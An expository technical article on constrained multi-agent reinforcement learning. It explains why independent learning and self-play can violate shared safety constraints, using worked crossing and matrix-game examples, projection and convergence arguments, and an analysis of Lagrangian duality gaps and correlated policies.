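# Why independent learning and self-play fail when agents share safety constraints

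## Constraints that depend on what other agents do

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, shifting towards actions that bring more numerical reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, and one agent's reward may depend on what the others do. Typical examples are robots that work side by side, cars that share roads and transmitters that share a radio band. Designers of such systems usually also want to limit things like collisions and total power. Many of these limits apply to the agents jointly, so whether one agent's behaviour is acceptable depends on how the others behave. The common ways of training several agents rely on assumptions that fail under such limits.

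### Two cars at a crossing

Two cars reach a crossing at the same moment from different roads. Each either goes or waits. The traffic rules forbid only one of the four pairs of choices, (go, go), which leaves

$$F=\{(\text{go},\text{wait}),\ (\text{wait},\text{go}),\ (\text{wait},\text{wait})\}.$$

A product set is a set of joint choices obtained by letting each agent choose freely from its own fixed set. The set of safe pairs, $F$, is not a product set. Suppose car 1 chooses from a set $A_1$ and car 2 from a set $A_2$, and the resulting pairs include both (go, wait) and (wait, go). Then $A_1$ and $A_2$ both contain "go", so the pairs also include (go, go), which is unsafe. Separate rules for each car therefore cannot allow exactly the safe pairs. The largest safe product sets let one car choose freely and make the other always wait, which gives the first car a permanent right of way.

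Giving crashes a low payoff does not by itself enforce a limit on them. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the game of Chicken, which has the same structure as the crossing. Each of two players chooses to be peaceful or aggressive. Both get 8 if both are peaceful, a lone aggressor gets 10 and leaves the other player 3, and both get 0 if both are aggressive. In one equilibrium, each player independently chooses aggression with probability 2/5, so both are aggressive 16% of the time, even though that is the worst outcome for each of them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that a single agent with a penalty of −100 on collisions may still choose a collision if it expects enough reward elsewhere.

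So let the cars randomise, and put a limit on the result. Car 1 goes with probability $p$ and car 2 with probability $q$, independently of each other. (A joint policy in which the agents randomise independently is a product policy.) They collide with probability $pq$, and the limit is

$$pq\le 0.1,$$

which would be absurdly lax for real traffic but keeps the numbers readable. The points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perfectly safe, because one car always waits. Halfway between them lies $(0.5,0.5)$, where the collision probability is 0.25. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the set of safe pairs $(p,q)$ is not convex.

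For a fixed $q$, the safe values of $p$ form an interval from 0 to $\min(1,\,0.1/q)$, or all of $[0,1]$ when $q=0$. Car 1 may go with probability up to 0.2 if its partner goes half the time, but only up to 0.1 if its partner always goes. The expression $pq$ is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, but it is not convex in the two together. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies constraints of this kind, where each agent's safe choices form a convex set when the others' choices are fixed, but the set of safe joint choices need not be convex. One of its test games caps the product of two players' efforts at 0.15.

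At the midpoint, the cars collide with probability 0.25 because they choose independently. If a traffic light instead picks one car at random, with equal probability, and shows green only to that car, each car still goes half the time, but the collision probability is zero. The light produces a correlated policy, in which a common signal links the agents' random choices.

A shared limit can also couple agents when the joint safe region is convex. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, a survey by Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), uses the example $x_1+x_2\le 1$. This region is convex, but it is not a product set, because it contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but not $(1,1)$. The survey adds that in practice the joint region is likely to be convex only when the shared constraints are linear. Collision probability is not linear, so a limit on it is unlikely to give a convex region.

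### Markov games with limits on cost

At the crossing, the agents face one situation and choose once. A Markov game extends this to many situations and repeated choices. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) defines it for $n$ agents and episodes of $H$ steps. At step $h$, the game is in a state $s_h$ and the agents choose a joint action $a_h=(a_{1,h},\dots,a_{n,h})$. Agent $i$ receives a reward $r_{i,h}(s_h,a_h)$, and the next state is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on $s_h$ and $a_h$.

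A policy $\pi_i$ assigns to each step and state a probability distribution over agent $i$'s actions. The joint policy is $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. The expected reward of agent $i$ is

$$V^{r_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_{i,h}(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

Safety enters through a cost function $c$, which also attaches a number to each state and joint action. The expected cost $V^{c}(\pi)$ is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r_i$, and the designer sets a limit $\alpha$ on it. With several costs $c_1,\dots,c_k$ and limits $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$, the joint feasible set is

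$$\Pi_C=\{\pi : V^{c_j}(\pi)\le\alpha_j \text{ for every } j\}.$$

The feasible response set of agent $i$ contains the policies it may use, given what the others currently do:

$$\Pi_C^i(\pi_{-i})=\{\pi_i : (\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\in\Pi_C\}.$$

The crossing has one state and one step. The cost is 1 for (go, go) and 0 otherwise, so $V^c=pq$, and $\alpha=0.1$. Car 1's feasible response set is therefore $[0,\min(1,0.1/q)]$. Some papers, such as Jordan and Kamgarpour's, reverse the signs and require constraint functions to stay above a threshold.

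A coupled constraint is a limit whose value depends on the joint policy. Alatur and colleagues give the example of collision avoidance at an intersection, where whether an action causes a collision depends on the actions of all the cars there. The constraint may even be the only connection between the agents, so that no agent affects another's state or reward. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) describes two such cases: buildings that each control their own energy use but draw on one grid, and vehicles that plan their own routes but share a depot's charging points.

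A shared constraint is a coupled constraint with the same function and the same limit for every agent. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) names traffic rules as an instance. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) likewise places one cost on the joint action and one budget on each episode, while each agent draws its own action separately. Under non-shared constraints, agent $i$ has a cost $c_i$ and a limit $\alpha_i$ of its own, and its feasible response set becomes

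$$\{\pi_i : V^{c_i}(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\le\alpha_i\},$$

whatever $\pi_i$ does to the costs of the others. Separate costs need not mean separate problems. In the model of *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025), each cost depends only on the state and on one agent's own action. But the state depends on what everybody did earlier, so the expected cost is still a function of the joint policy.

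### Equilibrium when the options move

Agents with different rewards can rarely all have their best outcome at once, so researchers look for a joint policy that no agent wants to leave on its own. A constrained Nash equilibrium is a feasible joint policy $\pi^*$ such that, for every agent $i$,

$$V^{r_i}(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\le V^{r_i}(\pi^*)\quad\text{for all }\pi_i\in\Pi_C^i(\pi_{-i}^*).$$

Deviations count only if they respect the limit. An approximate version allows a gain of at most $\varepsilon$.

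Suppose each car earns 1 for going and 0 for waiting, so the expected rewards are $p$ and $q$. Without a limit, both cars always go. Under the limit $pq\le 0.1$, the safe point $(1,0)$ is not an equilibrium, because car 2 can raise $q$ to 0.1 and stay within the limit. The equilibria are exactly the points on the curve $pq=0.1$ from $(1,0.1)$ through roughly $(0.316,0.316)$ to $(0.1,1)$. There are infinitely many, and the definition of equilibrium gives no way to choose among them.

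The outcome changes considerably when the agents have different limits. Suppose the owner of car 1 accepts a collision probability of only 0.05, while the owner of car 2 accepts 0.1. At $(0.5,0.1)$, car 1 is exactly at its limit, but car 2 can still double $q$, which would put car 1 over its limit. Following the best responses leads to the only equilibrium, $(0.05,1)$, where car 2 always goes and car 1, which has the stricter limit, nearly always waits.

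Many of the positive results concern games with a potential. A game is a potential game if there is one function $\Phi$ of the joint policy with

$$\Phi(\pi')-\Phi(\pi)=V^{r_i}(\pi')-V^{r_i}(\pi)$$

for every agent $i$ and every two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that differ only in agent $i$'s policy. If all agents receive the same reward, $\Phi$ is simply that reward's expected value. At the crossing $\Phi=p+q$ works, although the cars' interests conflict. A Markov game with a potential and with coupled constraints on expected cost is a constrained Markov potential game, or CMPG. Alatur and colleagues prove that any joint policy that maximises $\Phi$ over $\Pi_C$ is a constrained Nash equilibrium. They also show that the usual way of finding such a maximum, pricing the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, can leave a duality gap and return unsafe policies.

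The maximum can be unfair. On the curve $pq=0.1$, the sum $p+q$ is lowest at the even split, about 0.63, and rises to 1.1 at either end, so maximising the potential gives one car almost complete priority.

Economists studied constraints that depend on other agents' actions decades before anyone trained agents under them. *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (Debreu, 2013, the online edition of a 1952 paper) describes agents who must each choose from a subset of actions that depends on what all the others do. Debreu and Arrow (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, called such a model an "abstract economy". In it, a household's budget depends on prices, which a fictitious extra player sets. Later authors used the terms "pseudo-game" and "generalised Nash equilibrium", which is another name for the constrained Nash equilibrium. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality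 Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) still uses that name and defines the equilibrium in the same way for games with nonlinear shared constraints.

Goktas, Parkes and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers*, describe an ordinary game as a pseudo-game in which each player's feasible set stays constant. They distinguish pseudo-games from games like chess, where one player's move also changes the other's options, because players of a pseudo-game choose simultaneously rather than in turn. They also point out that converting a pseudo-game into an ordinary game by penalising forbidden actions generally changes its equilibria.

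The prefix "pseudo" reflects the objection that an abstract economy is not a game. Facchinei and Kanzow quote the economist Tatsuro Ichiishi, who argued this in 1983. Each player must know the others' strategies to know its own feasible set, so if all choose at once, nothing ensures that the constraint holds. Facchinei and Kanzow find this view too narrow. In one of their examples, an engineer computes the equilibrium of a pseudo-game between telephone wires and sets each wire's transmission power accordingly, so no player has to choose a strategy. This answers the objection for a planner, but it helps much less when agents must find the equilibrium by acting, because they then choose simultaneously and repeatedly.

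### Limits on average and limits at every step

The condition $V^c(\pi)\le\alpha$ bounds an average over many episodes. Two cars with $pq=0.1$ satisfy it and still collide in one approach out of ten. In longer episodes the average can also hide where the cost falls: a fleet may keep within one collision per hundred crossings and have every one of its collisions at the same blind junction. A stepwise limit is stricter. It requires

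$$c(s_h,a_h)=0\quad\text{at every step } h,\text{ with probability 1,}$$

or, more generally, that the cost stay below some bound each time.

The right kind of constraint depends on the application. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* classes collision avoidance among drones as a limit on every state, a bound on network delay as a statistical limit over a window of time, and a battery reserve as a limit on the whole mission. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) similarly separates collision avoidance from softer constraints such as average delay or average power, but its formal constraint, like that of Alatur and colleagues, is on expected cost. A guarantee of this form suits average delay, but it limits only the expected rate of collisions and does not rule them out.

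Setting $\alpha=0$ recovers the stepwise limit, because costs are never negative and an expected cost of zero therefore means that no cost ever occurs. At the crossing, the limit becomes $pq=0$, and the joint feasible set shrinks to two edges of the unit square, where one car or the other must always wait. But many algorithms need a starting policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, as Jordan and colleagues assume, and no policy has an expected cost below zero.

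### What independent learning and self-play take for granted

In independent learning, each agent updates its own policy from its own observations, rewards and costs, without seeing the other agents' policies. In Jordan and colleagues' setting, an agent records the state, its own action, its own reward and the shared cost at each step of an episode. The reward and cost depend on all the agents' actions, but each agent sees only its own action. Jordan and Kamgarpour use a noise-free version in which each agent receives, in each round, the gradient of its own reward with respect to its own strategy, along with the value of each constraint and its gradient with respect to that strategy. They rule out communication and shared randomness.

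Independent learning is attractive in practice because its difficulty does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, nobody has to disclose private data, and no central computer has to communicate with every agent. However, *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) reports that the link between independent learning and equilibrium is well understood for one-shot games but much less so for Markov games, even without constraints.

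Self-play means training a policy against, or together with, current or past copies of itself. Unlike an independent learner, the training process has access to all the copies, so it can freeze any of them, replay it, or read its action probabilities, even if each copy acts only on its own observations during an episode. But the process doesn't train the policy with agents that are not copies. Self-play and independent learning can overlap, since theorists also use "self-play" for settings where every agent runs the same independent learning rule.

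Both methods work most comfortably when the joint feasible set is a product, $\Pi_C=X_1\times\dots\times X_n$, with a fixed set $X_i$ for each agent. A standard update is then

$$\pi_i\leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{X_i}\big[\pi_i+\eta\,\nabla_{\pi_i}V^{r_i}(\pi)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and the projection $\mathrm{Proj}_{X_i}$ returns the nearest point of $X_i$. Agent $i$ can project without knowing anything about the others, and if all agents do so at the same instant the result lies in $\Pi_C$.

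At the crossing, car 1 would have to project onto $[0,\min(1,0.1/q)]$, but an independent learner does not observe $q$. It can sometimes infer $q$ from the shared cost. A car that goes half the time and logs a collision in 5% of approaches can work out that $q=0.1$. But a car that always waits logs no collisions whatever its partner does, so it cannot tell from its own record whether the constraint would let it go on every approach or only one in ten.

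If the safe set is a product, safe policies chosen separately are also safe together. If $\pi_1$ comes from one safe joint policy and $\pi_2$ from another, the pair is still in $X_1\times X_2$. The crossing lacks this property. The joint policies $(1,0.1)$ and $(0.1,1)$ are both safe equilibria, but combining car 1's policy from the first with car 2's from the second gives $(1,1)$, and the cars collide every time.

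Jordan and colleagues note that, even under coupled constraints, agent $i$ faces a constrained Markov decision process if the others keep their policies fixed. This is the single-agent version of the model, with fixed rewards, transitions and feasible set, and they note that good methods exist for solving it. But when agents learn at the same time, their policies change. A partner's update can then make agent $i$'s current policy less rewarding, and under a coupled constraint it can also make that policy impermissible, which cannot happen with product sets. For example, a car that goes with probability 0.2 is just within the limit while its partner goes with probability 0.5. If the partner moves to 0.6, the collision probability rises to 0.12, and the first car exceeds the limit without having changed its policy.

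## Two agents updating at the same time: safe separately, unsafe together

When both cars at the crossing change their policies at once, the two changes together can break the limit even if each car checked beforehand that its own change respects it. Alatur and colleagues describe a small game where this can happen even though the two agents want the same thing.

### A common reward with one costly outcome

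Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2, once and independently. They share one reward and one cost. With agent 1's action as the row and agent 2's as the column, the rewards $A$ and the costs $B$ are

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}3&2\\2&4\end{bmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The pair (2, 2) has the highest reward and is the only pair with a cost. The limit on expected cost is 1/2, so the agents may play (2, 2) at most half the time.

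Let $p$ be the probability that agent 1 chooses action 2, and $q$ the same for agent 2. Weighting the four rewards by their probabilities gives

$$V^r=3(1-p)(1-q)+2p(1-q)+2(1-p)q+4pq=3-p-q+3pq,$$

and the constraint is

$$V^c=pq\le \tfrac12 .$$

The constraint has the same form as at the crossing, but the incentives differ. Going always paid there, whatever the other car did. Here the gain to agent 1 from raising $p$ is

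$$\frac{\partial V^r}{\partial p}=3q-1,$$

so action 2 is worth choosing only if the partner chooses it more than a third of the time. Since the reward is common, $V^r$ is also the potential.

Alatur and colleagues find that the best safe product policy has $p=q=\sqrt{1/2}\approx 0.707$, with a reward of about 3.09. They designed the game to demonstrate a duality gap, not to study learning, so the update sequences below are calculated from their matrices and are not results from their paper.

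### Both agents use up the same slack

The agents start at $(0.5,0.5)$, where the cost is 0.25 and the reward is 2.75. Agent 1 must satisfy $0.5\,p\le 0.5$, which allows every $p$ from 0 to 1. Agent 2 chooses action 2 often enough to make that action worthwhile for agent 1, so agent 1's best response is $p=1$. If only agent 1 moved, the pair would be $(1,0.5)$, with a cost of 0.5, exactly the limit, and a reward of 3. But agent 2 does the same calculation and also picks 1. When both move at once, the pair becomes $(1,1)$ and the cost is 1, twice the limit.

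In the next round, each agent faces a partner that always chooses action 2. Each agent still chooses action 2 as often as the limit allows, which is now with probability 0.5. This returns both agents to where they started, and the cycle repeats for as long as they keep updating this way.

Neither agent is wrong about its partner's current policy. If the changes are $\Delta p$ and $\Delta q$, the cost changes by

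$$q\,\Delta p+p\,\Delta q+\Delta p\,\Delta q .$$

Agent 1 checks that the first term is no larger than the slack, which is the distance between the current cost and the limit. Agent 2 does the same for the second term, and neither agent checks the third. At $(0.5,0.5)$ the slack and each of the three terms equal 0.25, so both checks pass, but the cost rises by 0.75, three times the slack.

The same problem complicates proofs that an equilibrium exists. A standard proof maps each joint strategy to the players' simultaneous best responses and looks for a fixed point. Jordan and Kamgarpour cannot use this proof because, when the joint feasible set is not convex, the simultaneous responses may fall outside that set. They instead apply the best responses one player at a time.

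Some learning rules that do not settle down still converge when their policies are averaged over time. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, point out that multiplicative weights, a rule that shifts probability towards actions that have produced high rewards, converges on average in zero-sum matrix games, although there is often no such guarantee for its latest policies. Averaging does not help here, because the cost is still above 0.5. The mean cost over the cycle is $(0.25+1)/2=0.625$, and if each agent instead adopts its own average policy, the pair is $(0.75,0.75)$, with a cost of 0.5625.

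The starting point is not to blame. Whenever $p$ and $q$ both lie between 1/2 and 1, simultaneous best responses give

$$(p,q)\;\mapsto\;\Big(\frac{1}{2q},\frac{1}{2p}\Big),$$

and applying this map twice returns the original pair. If the cost is $C$ in one round, it is $1/(4C)$ in the next. The two costs multiply to 1/4, so unless both equal 1/2, one of them is over the limit. The mean cost and the cost of the averaged policies are

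$$\frac12\Big(C+\frac1{4C}\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac14\Big(C+1+\frac1{4C}\Big),$$

and both exceed 1/2 for every $C$ other than 1/2.

### Shorter steps make the cycle smaller

Jumping to a best response is an extreme way to learn. Suppose each agent takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ instead and then projects onto its own feasible response set, computed from its partner's current policy. If $q>1/3$, agent 1's update is

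$$p\leftarrow\min\Big\{\,p+\eta(3q-1),\;\frac{1}{2q},\;1\Big\},$$

and agent 2 does the same with the roles exchanged.

If the agents start with equal probabilities of 1/2 or more, the probabilities stay equal and never fall below 1/2, so a single number $p$ describes both agents. Whenever the projection binds on both, it replaces $p$ with $1/(2p)$. Applying this map twice returns the original value. For example, 0.70 goes to about 0.714 and then back to 0.70, and the costs alternate between 0.49 and 0.51.

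For $p$ between 1/2 and $\sqrt{1/2}$, the projection binds when

$$\eta\;\ge\;\frac{1-2p^2}{2p(3p-1)} .$$

At $p=0.5$ this requires a step size of $\eta\ge 1$, and a step that large reproduces the full cycle between 0.5 and 1. At $p=0.70$ a step size of 0.013 is enough. When $p$ is above $\sqrt{1/2}$, the pair is already over the limit, and the projection binds for every positive step size.

A step size below the threshold does not make the agents safe. From 0.70 with $\eta=0.01$, both agents move to 0.711 without touching their own bounds of 0.714, and the cost is already 0.506. The next projection sends them back to 0.703, and they alternate from then on. These are the cycles that follow from a start at $(0.70,0.70)$:

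| Step size $\eta$ | Both agents alternate between | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.013 or more | 0.700 and 0.714 | 0.490 and 0.510 |
| 0.01 | 0.703 and 0.711 | 0.495 and 0.506 |
| 0.005 | 0.7055 and 0.7087 | 0.498 and 0.502 |
| 0.001 | 0.7066 and 0.7076 | 0.4994 and 0.5006 |

For small steps, the agents exceed the limit by at most about $0.8\eta$, which a designer might tolerate. But they still break the limit in every second round, and the mean cost over the cycle stays above 1/2.

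The violation happens because each agent uses all the slack it sees. If each instead moves only a quarter of the way to its bound, they go from 0.5 to 0.625, then to about 0.669 and 0.688, approaching 0.707 from below without crossing it. If each moves half the way, the first step takes them to $(0.75,0.75)$, which is over the limit. With $n$ agents and a cost equal to the product of their $n$ probabilities, each must move less than $1/n$ of the way to its bound once the cost is near the limit. This rule works only if every agent follows it and knows how many others there are.

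### When the permitted policies move as well

Simultaneous learning can go wrong even without a constraint. If the game has no limit and the agents start at $(0.2,0.6)$, agent 1 switches completely to action 2 because its partner favours it, and agent 2 drops action 2 because its partner rarely uses it. This moves the pair to $(1,0)$. The next best responses give $(0,1)$, and the agents keep choosing different actions, with a reward of 2 every time.

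This is the ordinary non-stationarity of multi-agent learning. As Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, every agent treats its environment as fixed, but the environment changes as the others update their policies. These updates change the value of an agent's actions but not which policies it is allowed to use, since each agent may use any probability between 0 and 1 in every round.

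Shorter steps stop this cycle. With $\eta=0.1$ and no limit, the agents go from $(0.2,0.6)$ to $(0.28,0.56)$ and then to about $(0.348,0.544)$, and the reward rises from 2.56 to 2.63 and then 2.68. Both probabilities are then above 1/3, so both agents gain from raising them, and they continue to $(1,1)$, where the reward is 4.

Under the coupled constraint, agent 1's feasible response set also changes when its partner moves. In the cycle that began at $(0.5,0.5)$, the set alternates between $[0,1]$ and $[0,0.5]$. Past measurements of safety therefore go out of date together with past measurements of reward. An agent could measure precisely that the cost of $p=1$ is exactly at the limit against a partner at 0.5, but it could not use that measurement to determine whether $p=1$ is allowed once the partner has moved.

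Theoretical results cover rewards that change as other agents learn, even under quite difficult conditions. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) presents an algorithm that reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium even though each agent sees only noisy observations of its own state and cannot communicate with the others. Its further assumptions include that the game has a potential and that each agent influences only its own state transitions. But the agents affect one another only through rewards, and each chooses from a fixed set of policies.

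### What the unconstrained proof needs

Leonardos and colleagues prove convergence for independent policy gradient in Markov potential games without coupled constraints. All agents make the standard projected gradient update at the same time, and the fixed set $X_i$ contains every policy of agent $i$. The proof treats these separate updates as a single climb up the potential $\Phi$:

1. The gradient of agent $i$'s reward with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to that policy.
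2. The joint policy set is the product of the sets $X_i$, so projecting separately gives the same point as projecting the joint policy.
3. The gradient of $\Phi$ changes at most $\beta=2n\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^3$ times as fast as the policy, where $n$ is the number of agents, $A_{\max}$ the largest number of actions any of them has, and $\gamma<1$ the factor that discounts later rewards. With step size $1/\beta$, every update raises $\Phi$ by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance the joint policy moves.
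4. $\Phi$ is bounded, so the agents cannot keep making large moves. When a move is small enough, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy alone.

At least one of the first $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ joint policies is therefore an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium, whatever the starting policies. If the agents must estimate gradients from sampled play, and mix in some random actions to keep the estimates usable, the bound becomes $O(1/\varepsilon^6)$. Ding and colleagues later improved on this with a related parallel update whose iteration bound does not depend explicitly on the number of states. Their sample-based version needs $O(1/\varepsilon^5)$ samples, even when the state space is infinite.

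The potential must cover the whole Markov game, because a game can lack one even when each state taken alone is a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states and rewards that do not depend on the actions, so each state alone is trivially a potential game. Agent A earns 2 in one state, agent B earns 2 in the other, and the state changes exactly when their actions differ. In A's state, A wants the actions to match and B wants them to differ. The agents are therefore playing matching pennies over which state to be in, and the whole game has no potential. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* reports that, outside potential games, the positive results for Markov games with general rewards typically rely on coordination or on processing the policies afterwards.

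With a coupled constraint, the first step of the proof still holds, but the second fails. If the agents are at $(0.70,0.70)$ and $\eta=0.1$, the gradient step alone would move them to $(0.81,0.81)$. Projecting that point jointly onto the safe pairs gives $(0.707,0.707)$, with a cost of exactly 0.5. Projecting separately gives $(0.714,0.714)$, with a cost of 0.51. Agent 1 cannot compute the joint projection from its partner's current policy, because that projection depends on where the partner's gradient step leads.

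Once separate and joint projection differ, the potential is no longer guaranteed to rise. In this cycle it goes from 3.07 at 0.70 to 3.10 at 0.714 and back to 3.07. The best that any safe product policy can earn is 3.09, so the agents must give up reward to return within the limit. Without the limit, any step size $\eta$ up to 1/3 would keep the potential from falling, because the gradient of $\Phi$ in this game changes at most three times as fast as the policy. The cycle between 0.70 and 0.714 already appears at $\eta = 0.013$, which is about 25 times smaller.

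The measure of progress in Ding and colleagues' proof fails in a different way. In every round they take the largest gain any agent could get by switching to its best response, and they average these gains over all rounds. No gain can be negative, because an agent can always keep its policy. A small average therefore means that in some round nobody had much to gain, so that round's joint policy is an approximate equilibrium.

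Under the coupled limit, an agent's current policy may be forbidden. At $(1,1)$ an agent's best permitted response is 0.5, which lowers its reward from 4 to 3, a "gain" of −1. At $(0.5,0.5)$ the gain is 0.25. If the measure counts only permitted responses, it averages −0.375 over the cycle, while an exact equilibrium repeated in every round would score 0. The cycle scores better than an equilibrium because the reward that agents collect while breaking the limit counts in their favor.

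## Lagrange multipliers, the duality gap and correlated policies

An agent that gains from breaking a limit will stop if the penalty for each violation is large enough. The method of Lagrange multipliers searches for the right penalty. A designer subtracts a penalty of $\lambda\ge 0$ per unit of cost from the agents' rewards, lets them learn as if there were no limit, and then raises or lowers $\lambda$ depending on the cost they incurred.

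Alatur and colleagues prove that if every agent in a constrained Markov potential game is penalised with the same Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, so that agent $i$ receives $r_i-\lambda c$, the result is an ordinary Markov potential game. Each agent's set of allowed policies then no longer depends on what the others do, so the convergence proofs for independent policy gradient apply. For a single agent, the right $\lambda$ also recovers the best safe reward, but if several agents randomise independently, there may be no $\lambda$ that does so.

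### Finding the price

Take a single agent with the limit $V^c(\pi)\le\alpha$. Its priced objective is the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V^r(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(\alpha-V^c(\pi)\big),$$

and the method goes as follows:

1. Start with $\lambda=0$.
2. Find a policy $\pi$ that maximises $L$ at the current price. Since $\lambda\alpha$ does not depend on the policy, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward $r-\lambda c$.
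3. Measure the policy's cost and set $\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta(V^c(\pi)-\alpha)\}$. The price rises if the policy is over the limit and falls if it is under.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Let $d(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ over all policies for a given multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, and let $P^*$ be the best reward of any policy within the limit. A policy within the limit has $V^c\le\alpha$, so the term $\lambda(\alpha-V^c)$ is nonnegative and its Lagrangian is at least its reward. Therefore $d(\lambda)\ge P^*$ for every $\lambda\ge 0$. Step 3 moves $\lambda$ towards the minimum of $d$, which is the dual value $D^*$. The function $d$ is always convex, so this search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The remaining question is whether $D^*$ equals $P^*$. The difference between them is the duality gap, and strong duality means that it is zero.

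### Why a single agent has no gap

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove strong duality for one agent, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. The latter requirement is Slater's condition. The result is not obvious, because the expected reward is not concave in the policy: an agent that changes its action probabilities in one state also changes how often it visits the others. They get around this by describing a policy through its state-action frequencies,

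$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

which give the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The proof has four steps:

1. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in $\rho$. For example, $V^r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)$.
2. Any mixture of two policies' frequencies is the frequency table of some third policy. The agent obtains that policy by choosing $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$.
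3. Let $P(\alpha)$ be the best reward under the limit $\alpha$. If $\pi_1$ is best under $\alpha_1$ and $\pi_2$ is best under $\alpha_2$, the policy with the averaged frequencies has the average reward and costs at most the average of the two limits. The same holds for other weights, so $P$ is concave.
4. Slater's condition and a concave $P$ together imply that the gap is zero.

On a graph of $P$, each multiplier $\lambda$ corresponds to a line of slope $\lambda$ that touches the graph from above, and $d(\lambda)$ is the height of that line at the actual limit. If the graph is concave, one of these lines touches it at the limit. Otherwise, the graph can lie below all of them there, and the duality gap is the vertical distance at the limit between the graph and the lowest line.

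*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that, apart from the search for the multipliers, a constrained problem is no harder than an unconstrained one. This depends on the agent facing a single known or learnable environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) calculates a positive duality gap for one agent that must allow for a range of transition probabilities. Reward and constraint then have different worst cases, so a single frequency table no longer determines both. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to one value.

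### Independent agents cannot form the mixtures

In the matrix game from the previous section, two agents earn 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2 and 2 otherwise. They may both choose action 2 at most half the time.

Suppose first that one controller picks both actions. It can put any probabilities on the four pairs, and it does best to have both agents choose action 2 together with probability $\alpha$ and action 1 together otherwise. This gives $P(\alpha)=3+\alpha$, which is linear and therefore concave. At the limit of $\alpha=1/2$, the controller earns 3.5.

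Two independent agents that choose action 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$ earn $3-p-q+3pq$. For a given cost $pq=\alpha$ they earn most when $p=q=\sqrt\alpha$, but under a tight limit they do better by always choosing action 1. Hence

$$P(\alpha)=\begin{cases}3 & \text{if } 0\le\alpha\le 4/9,\\ 3-2\sqrt\alpha+3\alpha & \text{if } 4/9\le\alpha\le 1.\end{cases}$$

This graph is flat up to 4/9 and then curves upwards to 4, so it sags below the controller's line everywhere except at the ends. At $\alpha=1/2$ its height is $4.5-\sqrt2\approx 3.086$. (Alatur and colleagues give this value as 3.09 in one place and as 3 in another; 3.09 is right.)

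The dual value follows from the four deterministic pairs of actions. At a fixed price, $L$ is linear in $p$ when $q$ is fixed and linear in $q$ when $p$ is fixed, so it has a maximum at one of those pairs. Both agents choosing action 1 gives $3+\lambda/2$, both choosing action 2 gives $4-\lambda/2$, and different actions give only $2+\lambda/2$. Therefore

$$d(\lambda)=\max\{\,3+\lambda/2,\ \ 4-\lambda/2\,\},$$

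which is lowest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals 3.5. The gap is $\sqrt2-1\approx 0.414$.

At that price the Lagrangian simplifies to

$$L=3.5-\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big],$$

and the bracket is the probability that the two agents choose different actions. Independent agents can rule out a mismatch only if neither of them randomises. The dual problem therefore has just two solutions among product policies. In one, both agents always choose action 1 and leave the whole cost allowance unused. In the other, both always choose action 2 and incur twice the permitted cost.

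| Policy | Reward | Cost | Reward at price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose action 1 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Both choose action 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Each independently chooses action 2 with probability 0.707 | 3.09 | 0.5 | 3.09 |
| A common coin decides between both 1 and both 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

With a common coin, the agents can randomise and still match, so they earn exactly the dual value while staying within the limit. The best independent policy also uses the full allowance, but its agents mismatch 41.4% of the time, which accounts for the whole gap. The controller's problem has no duality gap, so for agents with a common reward, the gap is what they could gain from correlation. Alatur and colleagues make the same connection. They note that one could solve the game as a single-agent problem over joint actions, but the solution need not factor into separate policies.

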